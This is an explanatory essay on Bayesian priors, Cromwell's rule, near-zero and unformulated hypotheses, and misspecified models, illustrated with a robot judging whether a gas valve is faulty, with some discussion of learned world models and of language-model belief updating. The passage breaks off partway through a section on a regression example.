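# When learned world models assign near-zero prior to the true hypothesis

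## Priors, evidence and learned world models

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict what it will observe, including the results of its own actions. Engineers used to write such models by hand, but machines now learn many of them from data. A learner's starting assumptions limit which worlds it can come to believe in. In Bayesian statistics, the learner gives each possible world a probability and revises the probabilities as data arrive, but it can never raise one that began at zero.

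One small example is enough to explain the theory. A laboratory robot operates a valve on a pressurised gas line. The valve is either sound, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting on each use, or faulty, with a 1 in 5 chance. The robot cannot inspect the valve and sees only whether it bursts on each use.

### One update, in odds and in log-odds

A hypothesis is a description of the world specific enough to give a probability to anything the learner might observe. The robot has two, "sound" and "faulty". The prior, written w, is the probability of a hypothesis before a given piece of evidence arrives. If the laboratory's records show that one valve in a hundred is faulty, then w = 0.01 for "faulty". The likelihood is the probability a hypothesis gives to what actually happened. For a burst, it is 0.2 under "faulty" and 0.001 under "sound". The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after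 the evidence, and it becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence, as the statistician Dennis Lindley noted in *The philosophy of statistics* (2000).

Bayes' rule says that the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. With two hypotheses the arithmetic is easiest in odds, where the odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p):

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | faulty) / P(evidence | sound)

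Now the valve bursts. The prior odds that it was faulty were 1 to 99, and a faulty valve is 200 times more likely to burst than a sound one, so the posterior odds are 200 to 99, or a probability of about 67%. Despite this strong evidence, there is still about a one in three chance that the valve is sound, because sound valves were so much more common to begin with.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, states the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence" equals final log-odds. For hypotheses as definite as these two, the weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and evidence that doubles the odds adds one bit whatever the odds were before, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains. For the burst, the final log-odds are −6.63 + 7.64 = 1.01 bits, which is the same 200 to 99.

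| What the robot sees | Probability if faulty | Probability if sound | Likelihood ratio | Evidence weight for "faulty" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A burst | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 | +7.64 bits |
| No burst | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.80 | −0.32 bits |

Alan Turing used this sum for codebreaking in 1940 or 1941, with logarithms to base 10. He called the unit a ban, after Banbury, the town where his score sheets were printed. A use without a burst is worth slightly less than a tenth of a ban, which Good estimates is about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. A person watching the robot would hardly notice the evidence from one such use, but twenty of them add up to 6.4 bits in favour of "sound".

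Pieces of evidence can be added this way only if they are independent given each hypothesis (Good, *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*). If a first burst weakened a sound valve, a second burst would be weaker evidence of an original fault than the table indicates.

To forecast the next use, the robot averages the hypotheses' forecasts, weighting each by that hypothesis's current probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution. Before the burst, the forecast is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.3%. After the burst, it is 0.67 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0.001, or 13.4%. No valve in the example bursts at either rate, because the forecast is a mixture to which each hypothesis contributes in proportion to its weight.

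### KL divergence

How fast the robot can expect to detect a faulty valve depends on the expected evidence per use, which is the average of the possible outcomes' evidence weights, taken in proportion to how often each outcome occurs. For a faulty valve, this is 0.2 × 7.64 − 0.8 × 0.32, or about 1.27 bits in favour of "faulty". For a sound valve, it is only 0.31 bits in favour of "sound".

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If p is the true distribution over outcomes and q is the distribution a hypothesis predicts, then

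D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Kullback and Leibler introduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence to discriminate between statistical populations. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, recalls that Turing had already used the same quantity, the expected weight of evidence, to judge in advance how much a codebreaking procedure would yield. When the true hypothesis is compared with a rival, the expected weight of evidence favours the truth unless the rival predicts exactly the same probabilities, in which case it is zero.

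The logarithm matters because, as Turing noticed, the average likelihood ratio in favour of a wrong hypothesis is exactly 1. When the valve is sound, the ratio for "faulty" averages 0.001 × 200 + 0.999 × 0.8008 = 1, so a robot that tracked average ratios would see no drift.

Expected values can also hide a lot of variation. If a valve is faulty, the expected log-odds of a fault rise by 1.27 bits per use, from −6.63 to above zero on the sixth use. But about a quarter of faulty valves get through six uses without bursting, and the robot would then put the probability of a fault at 0.27%, lower than its prior. Good recalled the variance in the wartime work as "disconcertingly large". For the valve, nearly all the evidence for a fault comes from bursts, the events a laboratory would most like to avoid.

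### World models with and without a list

The valve robot keeps its hypotheses in a list, but most learned systems do not. Researchers also use "world model" for some very different things. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the machine-learning use to a controller designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, with an added module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They find that later usage is fragmented. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reserves the term for predictors whose outputs are used for control, planning, simulation, evaluation or producing training data, which excludes systems that only generate plausible video. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds that papers using different senses of the term can report progress that nobody can compare. For the question of neglected hypotheses, the useful way to distinguish these systems is by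 where their hypotheses are and whether anyone can read off their probabilities.

When every hypothesis is listed explicitly, anyone can easily check whether each has positive prior weight. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) does this in a test called ProteinWorld. Each of its invented worlds has eight classes of protein and six available experiments. A language model receives the prior over the classes, the probabilities linking classes to measurements, and the results so far, and must return a posterior. A conventional program calculates the correct posterior, and KL divergence measures the difference between the two. In a second test, a game of twenty questions about animals, a complete list was impractical. The researchers kept a shortlist, filtered and extended it once per turn, and gave zero probability to every animal not on it. They acknowledge that this departs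 from strict Bayesian updating.

A robot's learned dynamics model contains no such list. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the common form as p_θ(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t). Given the history h of observations and actions, and the action a the robot is considering, the model returns probabilities for the next observation o. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. In Zhu's derivation, the distribution the model should approximate is an average over all the states and environments the robot might be in, weighted by their probability given the history. This is the posterior predictive again. A network trained well on many valves, one in a hundred of them faulty, would forecast a burst at 0.3% before the first burst and 13.4% after it, even though nothing inside the network is labelled "faulty". It is harder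 to say what the network would forecast if its training data had contained no faulty valves, and the answer depends partly on whether a neural network has a prior at all.

The action in that formula matters because a model trained on video without a record of the actions averages over whatever people did in the recordings. It gives no separate forecasts for opening the valve and leaving it shut, so it is of limited use for choosing between them.

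Some agents have no separate prediction module, but they may still carry a world model in their behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about agents that pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals and whose success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. For any such agent, in a finite environment that it observes fully and whose rules stay fixed, an algorithm can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The error for a transition of probability P is at most

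√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for the faulty valve's 1-in-5 burst probability is about 0.06, which is fairly tight. For the sound valve's 1-in-1,000 burst probability, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet this standard of competence while its implied model assigns that burst zero probability. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that there can be low-probability transitions that a capable but imperfect agent does not need to learn.

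Text describes many actions and their consequences, and Zhu argues that learning to predict it may teach a language model something about how the world responds to actions, though with no guarantee for unfamiliar interventions. A model's beliefs can be observed only through its outputs, so researchers ask it for a probability or read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how language models update under social pressure, defines a model's beliefs as these estimates, without assuming that they match anything inside the model.

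Elicited probability estimates are not always consistent with each other. Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that look fair at the stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, they could build a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. So the prior a model gives to a fault may have no single value unless we specify the conversation in which we ask for it.

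The evidence on updating is more encouraging. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models revise their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, Filbry and colleagues found large errors when models had to answer immediately and almost none when they could reason first. In a harder version, where the posterior has no closed-form solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct answer once it could run code. The ProteinWorld result is good evidence that models can calculate belief updates. Because the researchers supplied the hypotheses and the prior, it provides little evidence about which hypotheses models would consider unprompted.

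### Cromwell's rule

Even correct updating cannot raise a hypothesis's probability from zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero. In log-odds, the prior is minus infinity, which no finite sum of evidence can shift. A prior of 1 is also impossible to revise, since it gives every alternative zero. Lindley advised keeping priors of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) states the rule as a ban on giving probability 0 or 1 to any empirical hypothesis. Lindley's best-known version, which Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces, is to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". One in a million is enough, but with a prior of zero, even samples of the cheese brought back by astronauts would not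 change the probability.

Filbry and colleagues had the same problem with zero probabilities when scoring their models. If a model assigns 0 to a protein class that the correct calculation still allows, the KL divergence is infinite. They therefore raised any probability below one in a million to one in a million, the probability Lindley suggested leaving for the moon being made of green cheese, and rescaled the rest.

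A zero prior can also prevent evidence from being collected or accepted. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) gives the example of someone certain that Jupiter has no moons. This person may see no reason to look through a telescope, or may look, see bright spots, and dismiss them as an optical illusion.

Cromwell's rule applies to learners that update by Bayes' theorem, and other kinds of reasoner may escape it. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, report two experiments in which people's judgments seemed to move away from zero, and model the shift with quantum probability. A simpler explanation is that people who call something impossible seldom mean a probability of exactly zero. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an idealised mathematical reasoner that may assign probability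 0 for a time to a statement not yet proved or disproved, and still recover. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot recover from a zero prior, and Basieva and colleagues note that even a very low prior needs a tremendous amount of evidence to become a high posterior.

Lindley found it reassuring that scientists with different priors usually converge as data accumulate. Suppose three robots watch the same valve, with priors of 1%, 50% and 0 that it is faulty, and it bursts on two uses out of two. The first two robots now put "faulty" above 99.7%. The third stays at 0 and still forecasts a burst on the next use at 1 in 1,000, even though a sound valve would burst twice in two uses only one time in a million. The third robot broke Cromwell's rule, and if the valve is faulty, it ruled out the true hypothesis. What happens to a learner that does this, or to one whose prior on the truth is only very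 close to zero?

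## Zero, near-zero and never considered

A zero prior is only one of five ways for a learner to shut out a true hypothesis:

- The hypothesis has a prior of exactly zero, which makes it an excluded hypothesis.
- The hypothesis has a positive prior, but one so small that the evidence the learner can expect to get in time will not overcome it. This is a near-zero prior.
- Nobody has formulated the hypothesis, so it belongs at best to an unnamed "something else".
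- The hypothesis is on the list with a wrong likelihood, so the learner misreads the evidence for it.
- The learner starts with the hypothesis and loses it later, through approximation or overconfident updating.

Collecting more data of the same kind reliably fixes the problem only when the prior is small but positive. In the other cases, someone usually has to change the learner's assumptions or restore what it discarded.

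### The grain of truth condition

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses to which it gives nonzero probability. If the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, the prior contains a grain of truth, a term from game theory. Elsewhere this condition is usually called realizability, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes as a common assumption about Bayesian agents. A learner whose class does not contain the truth is misspecified. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) states that, for a Bayesian agent, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

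No prior can give positive probability to every hypothesis that might be true, and Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, stress that this holds in theory as well as in practice. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store an exact model of it. In games, assuming that every player's prior includes the truth can lead to a contradiction. Two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other correctly and both play to win, because each would use a correct prediction to make the other's prediction false.

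No evidence can raise a zero prior unless the evidence itself had probability zero, as Pruss (2021) points out in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*. Suppose a robot is certain that its valve is sound and that sound valves never burst. If the valve bursts, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, which is undefined, so somebody has to choose a new prior.

### The price of a small prior weight

A learner with a positive prior w can recover, and the cost is easy to derive. Let D be the KL divergence per observation. For a faulty valve, D is the earlier 1.27 bits, or 0.88 nats in natural logarithms. If w is small, the learner's log-odds start at about −ln(1/w) and rise by D per use on average. They reach zero, which means even odds, after about

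n ≈ ln(1/w) / D

uses.

| Prior weight on "faulty" | ln(1/w), in nats | Average uses to reach even odds | Bursts among them | Probability of "faulty" after 3 bursts in 20 uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 5 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 16 | 3 | 15% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 69.1 | 78 | 16 | about 10⁻²⁵ |
| 0 | infinite | never | never | 0 |

Individual results vary a lot around these averages because of luck. Three bursts bring the robot with the one-in-a-million prior to even odds only if they all come within the first 12 uses. After three bursts in 20 uses, the robot is only about 15% confident that the valve is faulty, whereas four bursts would have made it 98% confident. About 41% of faulty valves burst three times or fewer in 20 uses.

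The number of uses needed to overcome a small prior grows only with the logarithm of its inverse, so lowering the prior from one in a million to 10⁻³⁰ multiplies that number by only five. A prior of 10⁻³⁰ is not absurd. The Solomonoff prior, an idealised prior over computer programs, comes from feeding random coin flips to a universal computer, so a hypothesis that takes a 100-bit program to express is guaranteed a weight of only about 10⁻³⁰.

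Pruss argues that a theory such as relativity should be confirmable before the heat death of the universe, or perhaps within a human lifetime, and that a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would prevent this. People can distinguish only finitely many observations, and each takes time. In the valve example, though, about 261 uses would overcome even a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Pruss's general point still holds, but how small a prior is too small depends on how fast informative evidence arrives.

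The formula is also limited because it compares "faulty" only with "sound". Suppose the 10⁻³⁰ robot also gives a one-in-a-billion prior to the hypothesis that the valve is sound but a broken sensor reports a burst on one use in five. Every reported burst supports this hypothesis and "faulty" equally. After 78 uses the robot will be convinced that its sensor is broken, and "faulty" will still be 10²¹ times less probable. Only a different kind of evidence, such as looking at the valve, can distinguish the two hypotheses.

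Whether a prior counts as "near-zero" depends on how much evidence is available and how difficult or dangerous it is to collect. A prior of one in a million matters little to a manufacturer with records of thousands of valve uses, but it may be as bad as zero in a laboratory where a single burst can injure someone.

ln(1/w) also limits how badly a learner can forecast. The learner's forecast is a weighted mixture, so it gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, the same guarantee holds relative to every hypothesis in the class, true or false. The robot with a prior of 10⁻³⁰ can lose at most about 69 nats more than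 the true hypothesis, but there is no such limit if the prior is zero.

*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) gives a more general bound. The true parameters come from a distribution P, but the learner starts with a prior Q. If P and Q allow the same possibilities, the wrong prior adds at most D(P‖Q)/T to the bound on average error over T observations, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. When the truth is a single hypothesis with prior weight w, D(P‖Q) is again ln(1/w).

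The paper's contrasting example is a linear regression with d features, in which the learner is certain that one feature has no effect. The bound then contains a term 1/(2dσ²), where σ² is the noise variance, that does not shrink as data accumulate. With ten features and a noise variance of 1, this is a small but permanent loss of 0.05 nats per observation.

### Hypotheses nobody has formulated

A prior over a list of hypotheses does not define a probability for anything missing from the list. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example in a debate published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces. Someone who asks for the melting point of californium has already assumed that it has one, but californium might turn to gas without melting, or soften gradually like glass.

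Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for Salmonella. She assumes that her test strips are perfect, and that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a careless one. If she began undecided, she now thinks the kitchen is more than three million times as likely to be careless as careful. Then it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she had given contamination a prior of 1 in 6,000, it would now be her leading hypothesis.

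Standard Bayesian updating treats a hypothesis the inspector has not formulated like one with a prior of zero, so the five positive tests cannot raise its probability. They can still prompt her to think of it, because both of her hypotheses gave a very low probability to what happened, and other results would have been much less surprising. For that to happen, someone, or some procedure outside the updating rule, has to notice the poor fit and propose an alternative.

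Sometimes a learner's list of hypotheses is incomplete, but one of them still fits the data well. The phases of Venus that Galileo observed were impossible in Ptolemy's astronomy and certain in Copernicus's. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, points out that they were also certain in Tycho Brahe's system, where the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. A learner that considered only Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems would have become certain of Copernicus's because its list left out Tycho's.

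Savage's remedy was to add "something else" to the list of hypotheses. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony developed this idea as the catch-all hypothesis, which covers every possibility not explicitly listed, including an unforeseen truth. But updating requires a likelihood as well as a prior, and the likelihood is hard to specify for a catch-all. The statistician George Barnard raised this problem when he asked Savage for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else".

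Suppose the robot gives "sound" 98%, "faulty" 1% and "something else" 1%, and the valve bursts on each of its first three uses. The probability of this was one in a billion if the valve is sound and 0.8% if it is faulty. The posterior of "something else" is 99% if it made three bursts certain, perhaps because someone had set the gas pressure too high, and zero if it made them impossible. The definition of the catch-all does not specify how probable it makes the bursts, so its posterior could be anything from zero to 99%. A programmer could stipulate a burst probability of one half, but that would add another definite hypothesis to the list and still leave out all the remaining possibilities.

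Salmon calls the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable", because estimating it would mean predicting the future course of science. He proposes comparing only named theories. In the valve example, the odds of "faulty" against "sound" are about 80,000 to 1 whatever the catch-all's likelihood is, because that likelihood cancels out of the ratio. But the learner cannot judge from these odds whether either hypothesis is true. Lindley accepted this limit in the 1962 debate, arguing that all probabilities are conditional on something. Egon Pearson, another statistician there, replied that people start out knowing this and "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

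Pearson's complaint seems right for a learner that has to act. A robot deciding whether to open the valve needs the probability of a burst from any cause, which includes the cancelled term. Gelman and Shalizi likewise warn that including "none of the above" would generally change the posterior substantially. Wenmackers and Romeijn's "open-minded Bayesianism" keeps the catch-all's prior and likelihood as symbols without values.

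### Hypotheses the learner misreads or discards

A high prior does not protect against a wrong likelihood. Suppose the robot starts at 50% for "faulty" but believes that faulty valves mostly stick shut and burst only once in 10,000 uses. It then treats each burst as ten-to-one evidence for "sound". After 3 bursts in 20 uses, it puts "faulty" at 0.1%, and further bursts will make it more confident in the wrong answer.

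Salmon gives a real case from the history of astronomy. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, but nobody in Galileo's time could see them do so. The Copernican theory could account for this only if the stars were enormously far away. They are, but people thought such distances implausible, so they counted the missing shift against a theory that was right about the Earth's motion.

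One repair is to list "Copernicus with very distant stars" as a separate hypothesis. It predicts no visible shift, so its likelihood is correct, but people who find such distances incredible will give it a small prior. The misreading then becomes an ordinary problem of a low prior, which evidence can correct. For the robot, a bench test of valves already known to be faulty would be useful evidence because it bears directly on the likelihood.

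Likelihoods can also be wrong because the learner has not worked out what a hypothesis implies. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the starting conditions of its world but can calculate their consequences only very roughly. It has the right hypothesis but cannot tell how strongly each observation supports it.

A learner can also lose a true hypothesis that it once handled correctly. Suppose the valve robot saves memory by keeping a shortlist, as Filbry and colleagues did in their game of twenty questions, and deletes any hypothesis below 1 in 10,000. Starting from the usual 1% prior, it will delete "faulty" after 21 uses without a burst, a run that nearly 1 in 100 faulty valves would produce. An exact learner would still give "faulty" a probability of about 1 in 10,500, and could recover on average within 11 more uses. The robot cannot recover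 unless someone restores the hypothesis and, ideally, recalculates its weight from the full record.

Overconfident updating can do the same damage. Ordinary Bayesian conditioning treats its evidence as certain, so a robot that learns "the valve is sound" from an inspection certificate sets the probability of "faulty" to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a more general rule, Jeffrey conditionalization, which need not reduce any probability to zero. With this rule, the robot could assign "sound" a probability of 99.9% after reading the certificate. Three bursts in the next 20 uses would then raise the probability of "faulty" from 0.1% to 99.5%.

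### Exact values and useful approximations

So far the robot has considered just two burst rates. If it instead spreads its prior evenly over all rates between 0 and 1, every exact rate has probability zero, including the true one. The robot can still learn, because the interval from 0.19 to 0.21 has a prior of 2%, and evidence can raise that. After 3 bursts in 20 uses, the robot is 98% sure that the rate is above 1 in 20, although the probability of exactly 1 in 5 is still zero.

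For a continuous parameter, then, the prior weight near the truth is what matters. The earlier loss calculation still applies, with one extra term. If a neighbourhood of the truth has prior weight W, and every rate in it is within ε nats per use of the true rate, the learner's expected loss over T uses is at most ln(1/W) + Tε. For the interval from 0.19 to 0.21, ln(1/W) is 3.9 nats and ε is about 0.0003, so the expected loss over 1,000 uses is at most 4.3 nats. If a robot's prior covered only rates below 1 in 100, it would have no weight near the truth, and the robot would have no such guarantee.

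A hypothesis class can also be useful when none of its hypotheses is exactly true. Suppose a damaged valve bursts on 17% of uses. The original robot's model is misspecified because it includes only the rates 0.1% and 20%. The robot will still come to assign nearly all its probability to the valve being faulty, and it will forecast bursts nearly as well as it would with the correct rate. Gelman and Shalizi believe that all the models used in social science are false, and they judge whether to rely on one by whether it is close to the truth "in the respects which matter to us".

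Now suppose the valve bursts on 2% of uses, twenty times the rate for a sound valve. In the long run, a misspecified learner generally settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which is "sound" for any burst rate below about 4%. The robot will therefore grow more confident that this valve is sound and keep forecasting a burst at 1 in 1,000. The error is minor for predicting the next ordinary use, at about 0.04 nats, but it could be disastrous for deciding whether people may stand nearby.

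### The argument over regularity

Philosophers call a prior regular if it gives positive probability to every logically consistent possibility. The main argument for regularity is the one behind Cromwell's rule. John Kemeny and Shimony each published another argument in 1955, based on betting. A robot that gives zero probability to the valve being faulty should consider it fair to accept a bet in which it pays £1,000 if the valve is faulty and receives nothing if it is sound. The robot cannot gain from this bet and might lose. This is a weaker objection than the usual Dutch book, in which the loss is certain.

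Another argument for nonzero priors is that conditional probabilities are hard to define when the condition has probability zero. Pruss answers that this matters only for propositions a learner might receive as evidence, such as a reading of 3.1 volts on a meter. Nobody observes the whole theory of relativity, so the difficulty is no reason to put its prior above zero.

One objection to regularity is that conditioning violates it, because learning that something happened gives zero probability to its not having happened. Jeffrey conditionalization avoids this. Continuous parameters are a more serious objection, since spreading belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin doesn't seem irrational, yet it gives each exact bias probability zero. Some defenders of regularity respond by giving each exact bias an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive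 number.

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not help. Suppose a fair coin is tossed infinitely many times, and let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. The tosses from the second onwards form a sequence like the original, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Requiring heads on the first toss as well halves that probability, so x = x/2, and x must be zero. Howson (2019) rejects this argument in *Timothy Williamson’s coin-flipping argument*. Easwaran's *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, like Williamson, opposes the infinitesimal approach, and argues that its popularity comes from two mistakes. Another response is to give the exact bias probability zero but rank it as more probable than a contradiction.

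Regularity is too strict for a learner with limited time because it forbids the harmless zeros of a continuous prior. It is also too lenient, because it permits a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ on a hypothesis that the learner urgently needs to test. An infinitesimal prior satisfies regularity but is no better than zero in practice. It stays infinitesimal after three bursts in 20 uses, even though that evidence favours "faulty" by about 180,000 to 1.

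## What Bayesian theory predicts when the truth is left out

Two classic theorems give guarantees for a learner whose prior contains a grain of truth. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved the first in 1949, showing that with probability 1 the learner's posterior converges on the truth as data accumulate. Gelman and Shalizi reduce its conditions to two. The prior must support the truth, and the data must be rich enough for some method to identify it. The robot that could not tell a faulty valve from a broken sensor does not meet the second condition, because both hypotheses give every report the same probability.

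The probability in Doob's theorem is the learner's own. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) states the theorem for any hypothesis about the infinite sequence of observations. The learner gives probability 1 to its posterior converging to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. This convergence may fail on some sequences, but the learner gives them a total probability of zero.

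The guarantee also holds in the real world if the true hypothesis has positive prior weight. Suppose "faulty" has weight w > 0. Any event with probability p for a faulty valve then has a prior probability of at least wp, so a set of sequences with prior probability zero also has probability zero for a faulty valve. If the robot left "faulty" out, w is zero, and the bound no longer connects the robot's probabilities to what a faulty valve will do.

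David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the second theorem, which concerns forecasts, in 1962. Suppose the learner gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality, including events that involve the whole infinite future. Then its forecasts merge with those of someone who knows the truth, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. A grain of truth is enough, even a prior weight of 10⁻³⁰. The robot with an even prior over all burst rates does not meet the condition, because it gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 1 in 5. Its forecasts still converge for the next use, but not for the infinite future.

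### Convergence on the nearest hypothesis

Now suppose the robot's designer allowed only two burst rates, 0.001 and 0.01, but the valve bursts on one use in five. Each burst multiplies the odds in favour of 0.01 by ten, and each use without a burst lowers them by just under 1%. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the expected four bursts in 20 uses, it ends with odds of about 8,700 to 1 in favour of 0.01. It then forecasts a 1% chance of a burst on the next use, when the true chance is 20%.

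| Burst rate | KL divergence from the truth, in nats per use | Probability after 4 bursts in 20 uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 99.99% |
| 0.2 (excluded) | 0 | 0 |

The law of large numbers explains the result. Over many uses, the average log-likelihood of each hypothesis settles at its expected value, which is highest for the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The log-odds between the two rates therefore grow by the difference in their divergences, 0.45 nats per use, and the odds grow exponentially. Gelman and Shalizi give the general form. After n observations, the posterior of a hypothesis is roughly proportional to

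prior × exp(−n(d − d\*))

where d is its KL divergence from the truth and d\* is the smallest divergence in the class. The hypothesis that achieves d\* is the pseudo-true hypothesis. The same 20 uses favour the true rate over 0.01 by about 5,300 to 1, but the robot never makes that comparison.

Robert Berk studied this kind of convergence in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to very large hypothesis classes, such as all smooth curves. They assume independent observations from one fixed distribution, and their two main conditions concern the prior and the size of the class. In simplified form, for some distance εₙ that shrinks as n grows:

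- The prior weight of the hypotheses within about εₙ² nats of the pseudo-true one must be at least exp(−Lnεₙ²), where L is a constant.
- It must be possible to cover the hypotheses at any greater distance with at most exp(nεₙ²) sets, each of which the data can tell apart from the pseudo-true hypothesis.

The total posterior weight of hypotheses further away than a fixed multiple of εₙ then goes to zero. The second condition matters because a single bad hypothesis is unlikely to fit well by luck, but among a vast number of them some probably will. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives a simpler proof, and an example in which positive prior weight near the pseudo-true hypothesis is not enough.

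Converging on the pseudo-true hypothesis is sometimes enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve can wrongly assume normally distributed errors and still find the true curve. In other cases, a hypothesis's KL divergence from the truth is a poor guide to its usefulness. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that the logarithmic loss goes to infinity as the probability assigned to the observed outcome goes to zero, so one outlier can change the conclusion. Suppose the robot adds a third hypothesis, that the valve bursts on one use in five but never twice in a row. This is far closer to the truth than a rate of 0.01. But the first time the valve bursts twice in a row, which has about an even chance of happening within 20 uses, the robot rules out this hypothesis and is left with a rate of 0.01.

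The learner's stated uncertainty can be wrong even when its best estimate is right. With a correct model and plenty of data, a 95% posterior interval will contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Jewson explains that this no longer holds when the model is misspecified. Suppose a software fault makes the robot's log record every use twice, and the robot, which now allows any burst rate, treats the entries as independent. It will still converge on the right rate, but because it counts every use as two observations, its intervals are too narrow by a factor of √2. Its 95% intervals therefore contain the true rate only about 83% of the time.

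### Beliefs that never settle

A learner can converge on a pseudo-true hypothesis only if exactly one exists. Consider a learner that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and starts with a uniform prior over all biases. After h heads in n flips, it forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 50%. This is a tolerable approximation. The learner correctly predicts that half of the flips will be heads, but it loses 0.69 nats per flip because no fixed bias can represent the alternation.

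If the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the forecast never settles:

| Flips so far | Latest run | Total heads | Forecast for heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4 heads | 5 | 67% |
| 15 | 8 tails | 5 | 35% |
| 31 | 16 heads | 21 | 67% |
| 63 | 32 tails | 21 | 34% |
| 127 | 64 heads | 85 | 67% |
| 255 | 128 tails | 85 | 33% |

At the end of each run the learner leans towards the side that has just come up, and then the other side comes up twice as many times in a row. Its confidence makes these errors worse. After 127 flips it is more than 99.9% sure that the coin favours heads, and after 255 it gives that a probability below one in a million. Gong and colleagues describe how a learner with this prior swings in this way between near-certainty of the truth and near-certainty of a falsehood. Throughout, the learner is certain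 that the frequency of heads will eventually settle, because every hypothesis in its class implies that.

A Bayesian learner choosing between two equally good approximations can become very confident in one of them, even when the data come from a fair coin. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a learner that allows only a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. Each head adds two bits to the log-odds for 80% and each tail subtracts two, so the log-odds follow a random walk. After 100 flips, the learner has about a 37% chance of favouring one of the two by at least a million to one. The biologist Ziheng Yang conjectured that the same effect explains overconfident results in Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees.

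Berk showed that a posterior can alternate forever between equally good hypotheses. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) reports that a posterior may also never concentrate on a single pseudo-true parameter if the learner's actions influence what it observes.

### A regression misled by perfect data points

Grünwald and van Ommen's main finding is more surprising, because their class contains a unique best hypothesis that predicts well, yet ordinary data are enough to lead the learner away from it. The learner uses linear regression to predict a number Y, modeling it as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. It considers models with 0 to 50 inputs, all of which assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

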